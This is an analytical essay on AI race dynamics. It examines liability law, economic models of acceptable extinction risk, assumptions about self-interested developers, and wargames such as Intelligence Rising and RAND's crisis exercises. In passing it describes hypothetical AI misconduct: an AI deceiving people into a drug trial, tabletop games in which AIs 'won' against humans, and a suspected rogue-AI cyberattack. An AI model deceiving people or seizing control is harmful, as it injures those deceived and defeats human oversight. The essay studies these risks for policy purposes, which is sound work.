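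Insurance would help if companies bought it, but a company that can't pay for the full harm it might cause has little reason to. Someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses they could never have paid themselves. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance leads to proper care if the insurer can observe how careful its customer is and adjust the premium. If the insurer can't, full cover removes the customer's reason to take any care. Car insurers can base premiums on millions of past accidents, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, and no insurer could pay out $100 trillion.

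These failures all follow from the size of the harm and the number of victims. They are among the better-supported parts of the externality argument because deriving them requires no examples from past industries. They show that outside pressure on developers will be too weak.

### Making developers pay for near misses

Weil accepts that no court could collect damages after a catastrophe, and proposes charging developers for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 victims, that gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

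The award is 200 times the actual harm, and Weil concedes that courts dislike such multiples and normally require malice or recklessness. The award would have to be even higher to make a developer account for the full $2 billion before deployment. If only one such deployment in ten led to a lawsuit, it would have to be $20 billion, and at some point the developer would again be unable to pay.

The proposal depends on warning shots, accidents small enough for the developer to survive. Weil says that it fails for any risk that is unlikely to produce them. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also acknowledges that companies might learn to prevent the warning shots without doing much about the catastrophe. He would therefore base damages on how closely the two risks are connected, so that a company gains little by preventing only the small accidents.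 This requires a good estimate of that connection, but he points out that regulators also need to estimate catastrophic risks, and that a jury does so later, when it knows how a system has failed.

Tan is more optimistic about ordinary liability. He calculates that it would stop states from deploying at an expected loss if it were at least twice the loss each state would suffer. He argues that liability deters developers, even though no court could collect after an existential failure, because they can't tell beforehand whether a failure will be small or existential. That works only for failures that leave a court and a defendant able to pay.

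US legislators are considering several AI liability bills. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers for defective design or failure to warn (Barnes & Thornburg, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies but also override state AI laws. Representative Lori Trahan released the draft CLAIM Act in October 2026. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would make it easier for third parties to sue. Some senators also want to add criminal liability (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Shavell's analysis gives a reason for criminal liability, which is that the threat of prison can still deter people whose assets are too small for damages to matter.

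The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside a laboratory and they can't get access to it. Weil prefers strict liability on the grounds that a negligence rule requires only established precautions, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe. Both arguments are reasonable replies to Shavell's result, which assumes that a court knows what proper care is.

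Arguments for these remedies also use precedents. The institute compares frontier AI with other ultrahazardous activities, and Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares it with dynamite and pet tigers. These comparisons are about which legal rule is fair and consistent, so they can be sound even if AI developers behave very differently from people who use dynamite or keep tigers.

The remaining objections concern the limits of liability law. Weil notes that strong liability in one country may push development to another, and that it has little influence on governments, which are often immune from lawsuits. Liability also can't address the race itself. If one lab publishes research that helps its rivals catch up, and the leader then hurries and causes an accident, no court will hold the lab that published the research responsible.

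### How much risk should society accept?

To say that developers neglect a risk, we need to know roughly how much risk would be right. Jones estimates this for society as a whole. He assumes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but brings a yearly chance of extinction, and asks how long to keep using it. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption, so a 1 percent risk of extinction is as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. Ten percent growth outweighs that loss, but not the 12 percent loss from a 2 percent risk. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable to them, so at some point they should stop using AI.

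When society should stop depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If the risk of extinction is 1 percent a year and γ is 1, society should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk has reached 4 percent.

In a second model the risk comes all at once. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

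| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.01** | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| **2** | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| **3** | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

In Jones's model, when γ (which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value) is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little risk of extinction. Doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years justifies a great deal of risk, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people would disagree, and he notes that they might want lower limits on risk.

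Jones doesn't model developers, so his results can't show that they neglect anything. The results do show that taking some risk doesn't prove neglect. Applied to the opening example, they imply that if γ is 2 and AI brings growth but doesn't lengthen lives, 50 deployments that each add 0.1 points of risk would use up the entire 4.9 percent.

Jones also notes that waiting may be best if safety work can lower the risk. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to his model. An August 2025 correction to the paper reported that a coding error had affected its results on pauses, and that the corrected results favor a pause in some cases where the original results did not.

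Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, include private firms and ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In their main example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of eventually causing a disaster, on average after 20 years. If the disaster comes, half the sectors using the technology can't go back to the old one, and they suffer harm worth one to five times what they produce. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, and after 20 such years the chance that one is still coming has fallen to about 8 percent. In this example, society should therefore begin with the least dangerous sectors and take about 40 years to adopt the technology everywhere.

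If the technology improves faster, adoption should take almost 60 years. This result holds only if the harm grows in proportion to the technology's power and exceeds the benefits. When the harm is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

Firms in the model adopt too early because they count only part of the harm. For example, in a sector where the harm would be four times output, the firm counts only half of it. By the paper's formula, society should wait about 40 years to use the technology there, but the firm starts after about 29. Firms can also adopt in the wrong order, since AI disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social network. A single tax on all sectors can't correct the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe.

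They call the firms' behaviour a "textbook externality" but offer no evidence for it. They assume neglect in their model, and the 11 years follow from that assumption. A firm that counted the whole harm would wait as long as society should.

The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024) questions the case for delay by challenging this assumption. If people discover harms mainly by using AI, they learn little by waiting, and faster adoption can be better, especially if they can reverse it. This is a good argument for trying AI tutors in a few schools, which could learn from a failure and return to their old methods, but not for an experiment that could end in extinction.

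## Is the model of a self-interested developer itself drawn from past firms and states?

The firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adopt a dangerous technology too early because each counts its own profit and only part of the harm. Nearly every model of the AI race similarly assumes a developer that tries to raise its payoff, which is premise 4. Economists first used this assumption to describe ordinary companies, and scholars of international relations use a similar one to describe states. The argument may therefore depend on past firms and states even though it mentions none of them.

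People who think the model of a self-interested developer needs no precedent argue that a payoff can represent any goal, that competition removes developers that don't pursue profit, and that anyone can read what developers say they want and what the law requires of them.

### A payoff can stand for anything

This defence does not rely on past firms, but a payoff that can include anything predicts very little until someone specifies what it includes, as Amodei's account of Anthropic's mission showed.

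Assuming that a developer seeks profit doesn't fully specify its goal when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one release plan earns 10 for certain, while another earns 30 or loses 6 with equal odds, an average of 12. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, called it nonsensical to ask which of two such plans maximises profit, because each plan offers a range of outcomes and someone has to prefer one range to the other. A modeller who uses average profit therefore adds an assumption about attitudes to risk, which matters a good deal when one of the outcomes is a catastrophe.

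Modelling a developer as pursuing any payoff also assumes that its choices are consistent. They may not be, because a company or a government is made up of many people. For example, three directors might have to choose between releasing a model now, testing it for another month and cancelling it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Director A** | release | test | cancel |
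| **Director B** | test | cancel | release |
| **Director C** | cancel | release | test |

Two of the three board members prefer releasing to testing, two prefer testing to cancelling, and two prefer cancelling to releasing. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no payoff numbers can represent them. The mathematician Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. In practice a chief executive usually decides, but that is a fact about the company that doesn't follow from the mathematics.

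### Does competition remove everyone else?

The usual version of the market-selection defence comes from Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). Friedman argues that a business that happens to act as if it were maximising its returns will prosper and expand, whatever its managers think they are doing. Any other business tends to lose resources and can survive "only by the addition of resources from outside" (quoted in Dutta and Radner, *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, 1999).

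Alchian had made a more careful argument three years earlier. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist can predict which road will still have traffic, even though no traveller planned a route. The travellers who get through needed to find petrol, but they needn't be the best drivers. Firms likewise survive by making some profit, not the maximum, and they only have to do better than their actual competitors. If every AI lab were careful, competition would favour the best of those labs, and it would produce a reckless leader only if a reckless lab joined them.

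Selection also takes time. Suppose two developers start at the same size, and the one that hurries grows by a fixed proportion relative to the careful one each year.

| Yearly gain of the hurrying developer | Careful developer's share after 18 months | Time until its share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 23 years |
| 50% | 35% | 5.4 years |
| 200% | 16% | 2 years |

In Gan's baseline, the decisive period lasts eighteen months. The careful developer survives this period unless caution puts it at an extreme disadvantage. If it does, the argument depends on the safety–speed trade-off, which is the premise with the least evidence behind it.

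Investors might select among labs faster than customers do. For most of their history, OpenAI and Anthropic have spent more than they earned and covered the difference with investors' money, which is Friedman's exception. A lab that investors think is falling behind could lose its funding within months. But investors can also fund other kinds of developer. In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm whose technology could earn more than the market rate of return can pursue aims besides profit and still attract capital.

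Dutta and Radner's main result is that, after long enough, practically all the surviving firms are ones that did not maximise profit. An owner who maximises the value of a firm's payouts keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest, because beyond some point a dollar in the firm is worth less than a dollar in hand. Sooner or later a run of losses uses up the reserve. Suppose one year in four is bad, three bad years in a row ruin the firm, and a good year refills the reserve. The firm then lasts 84 years on average, whereas a firm that keeps adding to its reserve may never fail. This refutes Friedman's claim as a general rule, but it has little bearing on a race that might last a few years, because neither kind of firm would have time to disappear.

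Selection may even favour something worse than self-interest. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that when firms have market power, as the few leading AI developers probably do, a firm can outlast its rivals by hurting itself a little and them a lot. In the version of the opening courier example where police concentrate on lone speeders, a courier who speeds against a careful rival earns 40 instead of 50, so self-interest favours caution. But speeding also cuts the rival's earnings from 50 to 20, so if the higher earner takes over the street, the speeder wins. Selection on relative earnings turns the stag hunt into a game that favours recklessness, without changing what either courier earns from each combination of choices.

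Luck can have a similar effect. Alchian thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky rather than the careful. Suppose 100 developers each take a gamble with a 10% chance of growing tenfold and a 90% chance of failing, while 100 others double in size. About ten gamblers survive and become the largest developers, even though gambling returned half as much on average. People worried about the race could use this argument without claiming that anyone maximises anything, but they would still need to show that today's leaders got there by gambling.

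### What developers say and what the law requires

A developer's aims and duties can be observed directly, without relying on precedent, and they are more complicated than the pursuit of profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Under Delaware law, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Google's parent is an ordinary corporation, but courts rarely overrule a business decision that directors made in good faith. Directors of either kind of company could therefore choose a week of testing or six months of it and still meet their duties.

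Statements of purpose have a different weakness, because people may not know what explains their own behavior. Friedman compared asking businessmen about their decisions to asking octogenarians how they came to live so long, and he wanted evidence about what businessmen actually do. His comparison is unfair to some statements, since breaking a public commitment can hurt the developer that made it, but it is a good reason to prefer a record of conduct to a mission statement.

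Friedman's alternative was to judge a theory by its predictions, which again relies on precedent. He trusted the standard theory of prices because he thought it had worked well for past industries in Western economies. He also gave an example of a model failing when conditions change within one industry. He expected that treating American cigarette makers as perfect competitors would predict the effect of a higher cigarette tax quite well. The same assumption would have failed under the price controls of the Second World War, when costs rose and prices were fixed. Perfect competitors would have cut production, but the companies increased it, presumably to protect their brands and market shares. A good record in past industries is therefore not enough to justify applying the model to developers of superintelligence.

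### States and the security dilemma

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) explicitly models the system of states on economists' theory of markets, with states in place of firms and survival in place of profit. The three defences of the model fare about as well for states as for firms. "The national interest" can mean growth, territory or prestige, so it yields no predictions until someone specifies which. Selection is even slower than among firms, since conquest has eliminated hardly any states since 1945. Anyone can read official strategies and budgets, but governments have reasons to mislead their rivals.

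A fourth defence applies to states and starts from their situation instead of their wishes. Robert Jervis gave the classic account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

1. No world government protects states or enforces their promises.
2. A state that feels unsafe therefore arms itself.
3. Its neighbour can't be sure that the weapons are only for defence, and now feels less safe.
4. The neighbour arms too, and both may end up less safe than they began, although neither wanted a war.

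Jervis made the danger depend on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, so it does not follow from the absence of a world government alone, although it appears to. A small calculation shows how much the first condition matters. Suppose an attacker needs k units of force to defeat each of the defender's units, and two states begin with 100 units each.

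| k | At 100 units each | If one state doubles to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | both are safe | both are still safe |
| 1.5 | both are safe | the other needs more than 133, and then both are safe |
| 0.8 | neither is safe | no response can make both safe |

The endless race appears only when k is below 1. There is no world government in any of the three rows, so its absence can't be what produces the race.

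Fear also depends on more than the number of weapons. The political scientist Alexander Wendt observed that 500 British nuclear weapons worry the United States less than five North Korean ones. This one historical counterexample is enough to refute the claim that states without a common government must fear each other, but it takes many cases to show that they usually do and that they usually respond by arming. Scholars have drawn those cases largely from Europe before 1914 and from the Cold War. RAND's review of earlier work on the AI dilemma begins with that literature.

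The conditional part of the security dilemma is a deduction, but the claim that real states meet its conditions is mostly a generalisation from past cases. We can check some of these conditions directly for AI. The same data centre can train a medical model or a military one, so AI probably fails Jervis's test of whether defence can be distinguished from offence. Whether AI makes attack easier than defence is less clear, because a system that finds software flaws helps both those who exploit them and those who repair them. Beliefs about this balance also matter. Before 1914, European generals thought that attackers had the advantage, and trench warfare proved them wrong. A government could make the same mistake about AI, and tests of AI systems would not reveal it.

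### What can a theorem show about a real laboratory?

Even a well-supported account of what developers want has to go into a model, and the people in models are imaginary. In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000) asks how results about them can bear on anything real. One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which dimes and pennies are scattered over a board of 64 squares, with some squares left empty. If fewer than a third of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, it moves to the nearest empty square where at least a third would be. The coins tend to end up in sharply separated blocks, although the rule doesn't require so much separation.

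No real city is such a board. We could write every assumption into the statement as an "if", but Sugden says this would give us a theorem that makes no claim about any city. Applying the model to Chicago takes an inductive leap. He thinks the leap is better justified when the model describes a world that could be real, as a realistic novel does. The model's assumptions should be consistent with each other and with what we know about causes.

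Sugden also asks whether Cleveland's geography is any more like Baltimore's than like the checkerboard's. On his account, one real city can serve as a "natural model" of another. A precedent is then a model that was found rather than built, and applying it to a new case takes the same kind of leap as applying a built model.

Gilboa and colleagues regard models as theoretical cases to compare with real problems. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Theory predicts that if players care only about money, the first will offer very little and the second will quickly accept, but experiments found otherwise. Anyone who reads the theory as a rule has to say that the experiments refuted it. Gilboa and colleagues instead treat the theory and the experiments as two cases, and a person facing a real negotiation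 asks which one it resembles more. This is a fair description of how many economists work. It also means that observations can make a race model look less relevant but can never refute it, which should bother anyone who wants to learn whether the race argument is true.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Economics* that theory can help by exposing weaknesses in arguments. A model can do this even if it looks nothing like real laboratories. The 2013 model, for example, is a counterexample to the reasoning that sensible developers would never all take a risk that leaves every one of them worse off.

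#### When many models agree

Race models often imply that competition reduces safety. Whether their agreement counts as evidence depends on which assumptions they share. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) distinguishes three kinds of assumption. Substantial assumptions describe the cause the modeller is studying, such as the speed gained by skimping on safety. Galilean assumptions leave out other influences, such as regulators. Tractability assumptions, such as capabilities spread evenly from 0 to µ, only make the mathematics manageable. If a result holds when modellers replace one tractability assumption with another, it is less likely to be an artefact of either.

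Premise 4 does rather well on this test. The teams in the 2013 model calculate their best choice exactly, while the developers in Han and colleagues' model imitate whoever is doing better. Both models can produce too little safety, so the result doesn't depend on developers calculating exactly, though in both models they still respond to payoffs.

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, think that philosophers have greatly exaggerated the power of such agreement among models, and that it can help discover hypotheses but not confirm them. They object that models in a family are rarely independent, and that some false assumptions always remain. If five models each had a 20 percent chance of being misleading, and their errors were independent, the chance that all five misled us would be about 1 in 3,000. If all five share one assumption that has a 20 percent chance of being false,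 and the result depends on it, the chance is at least 1 in 5. Race models mostly share the assumption that skimping on safety speeds up development, so a sixth model with the same assumption would add little support.

In *Robustness Redux*, Odenbaugh adds a dilemma about the replacement assumption. If it is true, the modeller could have used it from the start. If it is another idealisation, the original worry applies to it too.

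Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, in *Robustness Analysis Disclaimer*, reply that no model is free of false assumptions, so requiring this would rule out every model. They require only that the false assumptions differ between models. In economic geography, for example, one model assumes that transport costs rise linearly with distance, and another assumes that part of the cargo melts on the way, like an iceberg. If industry clusters in both models, neither assumption explains the clustering. But the concession that matters most for AI is that agreement between models counts only if their shared core is reasonably realistic, and support for that core has to come from outside the models.

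### Will a developer cut testing when a rival is close?

This claim is central to the race argument. The 2013 model contains a version of it: when all capabilities are known, a leader takes fewer precautions if its lead is small than if it is large. The philosophers would differ considerably over what they needed before applying this to a laboratory.

| View | What would support the claim |
|---|---|
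| Gilboa and colleagues | the model, past product launches and experiments, each weighted by its likeness to the laboratory |
| Sugden | a model of a laboratory that could exist, and signs that the same cause operates in real ones |
| Kuorikoski and colleagues | the same result under different convenient assumptions, and outside evidence for the shared core |
| Odenbaugh and Alexandrova | data on testing, with agreement between models only a hint about where to look |

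The role of past industries is clearest in the first row. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from a new Airbus aircraft, and a congressional investigation counted that pressure among the causes of two crashes that killed 346 people. On Gilboa and colleagues' account, we can ask whether this case or the theorem is more like an AI company with a rival a month behind. It counts in the case's favour that Boeing was a real company with real managers. But Boeing also had a regulator that had to certify the aircraft, and a century of experience of how aeroplanes fail.

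The models don't all agree on the third row, which somewhat weakens the claim. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard that catches up can make the race safer, since it no longer has to gamble on technology it barely understands. In Fudenberg and Koh's, two firms that are level can coordinate their pace if each can see what the other does. These differences come from substantive assumptions, so they don't show that the 2013 result is an accident of its mathematics. But they do mean that before applying that result to a laboratory, we need to know whether the laboratory can respond to its rival and whether being behind forces it to use riskier methods.

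There is another way to argue for the claim, which doesn't treat any model as a picture of a laboratory.

1. More testing means a later release.
2. A later release costs a developer more when a rival is close.
3. A close rival doesn't make testing more valuable by as much.
4. The developer tests less when testing costs it more than before, relative to what it gains.

If all four statements are true of a developer, it follows logically that the developer will test less when a rival is close. This inference doesn't depend on a past industry or a judgment of similarity. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009) defend a similar view of modelling in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*. Against Sugden, they treat a model as an aid to inferring conclusions from assumptions, rather than as a substitute world that we compare with ours.

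Facts about AI can bear on each statement: release records on the first, sales after early and late releases on the second, and customers' reactions to failures on the third. The fourth statement is a much weaker form of premise 4 than the models use. It doesn't require a developer to maximise profit or to care only about itself. A lab satisfies it if it values safety enough to test for six months but would stop after five because of a close rival.

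None of the three defences establishes even this weak version, so the evidence has to come from how developers behave when the cost of testing changes. Predicting what a lab will do next year from what it did last year is still induction, and a new chief executive could make the prediction wrong. But it is a much safer inference than predicting the lab's behaviour from Boeing's.

Both verdicts on the models are therefore partly right. Applying the 2013 model's formula to OpenAI is reasoning by analogy, because nobody believes that its assumptions are literally true of OpenAI. The four statements need no analogy, because they could be literally true, but they imply only that testing falls, not by how much. The fall could be one day or three months, and that difference is most of what matters for the race argument. To estimate the size of the fall, we need either a formula, whose resemblance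 to the laboratory someone has to judge, or enough records of AI developers' testing.

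## Can wargames replace historical evidence?

Nobody has records of companies or states racing to build superintelligence, so some researchers ask people to act the race out. In a wargame, players take the roles of governments, companies or armies and decide turn by turn how to respond to an imagined crisis. A tabletop exercise is a short version that can be played in a few hours. Designers write the rules and the opening scenario, and referees judge whether each move succeeds.

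People often cite wargame results as support for the race argument. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that one wargaming project "validates growing alarm among many observers" that runaway competition will lead to the reckless use of unsafe technology. A game could validate that alarm only if competition made the players careless and the designers had not written that carelessness into the game.

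### Intelligence Rising

The project that Axios described is Intelligence Rising, a game about the years before AI transforms society. Two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. In a turn, a team chooses two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among projects on a chart of future technologies. It can keep either choice secret. A facilitator, who also referees, then works out the results of all the teams' moves together. A team that reaches the most advanced AI usually rolls dice to find out whether that AI is safe.

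*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Its findings come from the recollections of the three people who facilitated the games, not from coded records of play. Each facilitator listed the patterns they had noticed, and the three then grouped their answers in a session led by a fourth co-author. They had forms completed after the games to help them remember, but only for 17 of the 43. Claims in the paper that something happened in most games are therefore based on the facilitators' impressions rather than a count.

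The facilitators remember players in company roles spending a good deal of time telling governments how important safety was. Those same players put most of their research into capability, and either ignored safety until the very end or tried to get governments to pay for it. No team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. (In some games, players did pause development at an earlier stage, which often led to a better ending.)

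Several teams often reached the most advanced AI together on the final turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and one failure was enough to cause a bad ending. If each of three teams had an 80 percent chance of success, all three would succeed only 51 percent of the time. In the 2013 model, by contrast, one team wins the race and only its precautions matter.

Cooperation was rare and usually came about when a government nationalised its companies or partnered with them. In the few games where the parties agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, defections were common. In quite a few other games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

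The most striking finding is that no team delayed deployment. If 43 real developers, chosen at random, had all refused to delay, we could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 7 percent of such developers would delay. The players had more reason than most people to be careful. At least 39 of the games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, in which many people work on AI risk.

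But the players were not a random sample of developers, and the game gave them reasons to hurry that a real developer lacks. A team that holds back on the final turn has no later turn in which to benefit, whereas a company that waits a month still exists afterward. The players also don't risk their lives in a simulated catastrophe. The result is a reason to look for the same behaviour in real companies, but it is weak evidence of how often they would behave that way.

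### RAND's crisis exercises

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, 10 to 16 players advise the US president on an AI crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players usually take the roles of senior security officials, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. There are no competing teams. Each exercise lasts two hours and has two turns. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counts 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play, which implies about 13 players per run. He describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

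The scenario closest to the race argument is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. According to *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players first learn from intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for government support because it has passed a threshold that it says amounts to AGI. The players have to judge what this means for national security and recommend a response.

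Players often recommended more investment, looser energy regulation and giving AI companies access to sensitive government data. They also wanted the government to be able to check technical claims for itself. Beyond that, their advice depended on what they believed about AI. Those who expected AGI to bring a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it bypassed normal government procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China.

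These disagreements about the value of winning and the danger of losing control determine whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The exercise shows that such beliefs shape the advice people give, but it can't show which beliefs are true. Predd and colleagues don't claim that it shows China would race, and it can't, because the designers wrote China's programme into the scenario and nobody played the Chinese government.

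The exercises are more realistic in their choice of players, though this varies a lot between runs. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on another scenario called Robot Insurgency, lists the players in four runs. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run all 11 players had government experience, and in another only one of 12 did.

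### Giving the caution to the other side

The AI Futures Project runs tabletop exercises about the last months before superintelligence, in which someone plays the AIs. One player has described two of these games. In one, the US government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's government was the worried and competent one, the other human players acted roughly as people expect their real counterparts to act, and the AIs won easily.

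The player attributes the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and would probably have won a race, so China was happy with almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. When the American government was ahead and unconcerned, a cautious China had nothing comparable to offer it. This explanation doesn't depend on a past arms race, and anyone can check its premise about computing power by finding out who owns the world's AI chips.

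The comparison also shows that a success rate from such games would mean little by itself. If the player is right, a hundred games might nearly all end well with a cautious United States, but nearly all end badly with a cautious China. We couldn't use either figure to estimate how likely a good outcome is, because the designers decided which government would be cautious.

Two games are weak evidence even that the switch caused the difference. If the set-up made no difference and humans won half of all games, this exact pair of results would still turn up a quarter of the time. The AIs' goals also varied, since they were drawn at random and could be friendly or hostile. A bolder player might have reversed the result of the second game. Someone else involved in it thought that China could have pushed harder for an early deal, and wanted to play again to see whether that would work.

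### How precedents get back in

A wargame doesn't have to mention the past, but its designers, players and referees all know some history, and that knowledge may influence the outcome.

The clearest case is a rule in Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that governments took roughly a century to bring deaths from car accidents under control and left social media unregulated for over a decade. With this in mind, they designed the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. They report that companies outpaced governments in most games. Citing cars, social media and Intelligence Rising as three separate pieces of evidence therefore counts the first two twice.

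To their credit, they list the relevant rules beside most of the patterns they report. The table gives some examples.

| Pattern | Related rule |
|---|---|
| Governments respond too late | Companies create new problems unless governments act early |
| Several teams finish together | Breakthroughs can become public, sometimes because the facilitator announces one |
| Parties break agreements | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply |
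| China nationalises companies more easily | American attempts must pass extra checks, representing opposition in Congress or the courts |
| Elections distract the United States | A dice roll, adjusted for events in the game, decides an election every two turns |

These rules allowed other outcomes. Government players could have acted early, and parties could have answered that they would comply. So the patterns partly reflect players' choices, but we can't tell how much without games under different rules.

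A rule can also prove accurate even if it had little support when the designers wrote it. Intelligence Rising's designers made AI progress faster than they themselves expected because they wanted players to take rapid change seriously. By 2024, they had checked the fast version against facts about AI, without using precedents, and thought it had been surprisingly close to reality.

Wargame players draw on the history they already know. Some strategists reason openly from the Cold War. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) base a plan for the transition to AGI on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. The players in Two Moonshots had to weigh faster American progress against "crisis stability", a concept from nuclear strategy.

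Players who reason from the Cold War may make a wargame more realistic, because real leaders may reason that way too. A president who believes that AI is an arms race may start one even if the belief is wrong. The Cold War would then have influenced the president's behaviour, whether or not it is good evidence about AI. But this realism depends on players reasoning as the real decision-makers would. The people who played Intelligence Rising were mostly young, well educated and from Europe or North America. They usually portrayed China as consistent and careful about safety, which shows how they imagine the Chinese government. Even American players found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one.

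Referees have the most freedom, because the rules can't cover every action that players invent. In Intelligence Rising, facilitators differed in how they decided whether a government could nationalise a company and how safe an advanced AI was. Historical cases can inform these judgments. When players resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future, Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested that the players might be overlooking precedents such as the East India Company. They also discuss the role of chance, mentioning Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, two Soviet officers whose decisions probably prevented nuclear war. A referee who has such cases in mind may be more willing to let a dangerous move succeed.

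The three facilitators also helped design the game, co-wrote the paper and regularly compared notes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list these facts among the study's limitations, along with the facilitators' similar age, gender and academic background. If the facilitators share a mistaken view of how AI companies work, it could affect all 43 games, and running more games would not correct it.

### What a game can discover

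The best defence of wargames is that they can reveal possibilities nobody had listed, and even a single, atypical game can do this. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. The simplest race models exclude this mistake because they assume that each side either holds back or races and that nobody confuses the two. *Tabletop Exercise Takeaways*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that eight exercises on crises with China and North Korea had outcomes the researchers had not fully anticipated, including the possibility that anxiety about escalation could make escalation more likely.

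The AI exercises have produced similar discoveries. In Robot Insurgency, a huge cyberattack hits the United States and the players don't at first know who is responsible. Smith and colleagues found that players who blamed China wanted an assertive response, including preparations for a conflict over Taiwan, while those who suspected a rogue AI wanted rapid cooperation with China. A government can't easily do both, so it could turn a danger it shares with its rival into a confrontation just by misjudging where an attack came from.

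After years of running Intelligence Rising, its facilitators came to think that a safe outcome may often require an agreement to protect the losing side's independence. A state that expects a rival to win and rule it has a reason to attack before the rival finishes, even if the rival's AI is perfectly safe. In the 2013 model, this guarantee would lower e, because losing the race would no longer be almost as bad as a disaster. The facilitators got the idea from watching games, but the reasoning is sound even without the games as evidence.

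However, games can't reveal what neither their designers nor their players think to include. Intelligence Rising has teams for companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft but none for start-ups, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues say were leading development of the most innovative AI.

### What would make the evidence stronger

The great advantage of wargames over history is that designers can change a single condition and play again. To test whether rewards for speed make players careless, researchers could randomly assign groups to a game in which the first team to finish takes the whole prize or one in which the teams share it. If players neglected safety equally in both versions, the winner-take-all prize would not be the cause.

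The rest of the game would have to stay the same. CSIS's two scenarios differed in both the adversary's strength and how far the crisis had advanced, so either could have caused a difference in players' reactions.

Such a test would also need many games. Suppose that 80 percent of games end badly when the winner takes everything and 50 percent do when the teams share the prize. Researchers would need about 39 games of each version, or 78 in total, to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising are just over half that total, and RAND's 52 runs average fewer than six per scenario.

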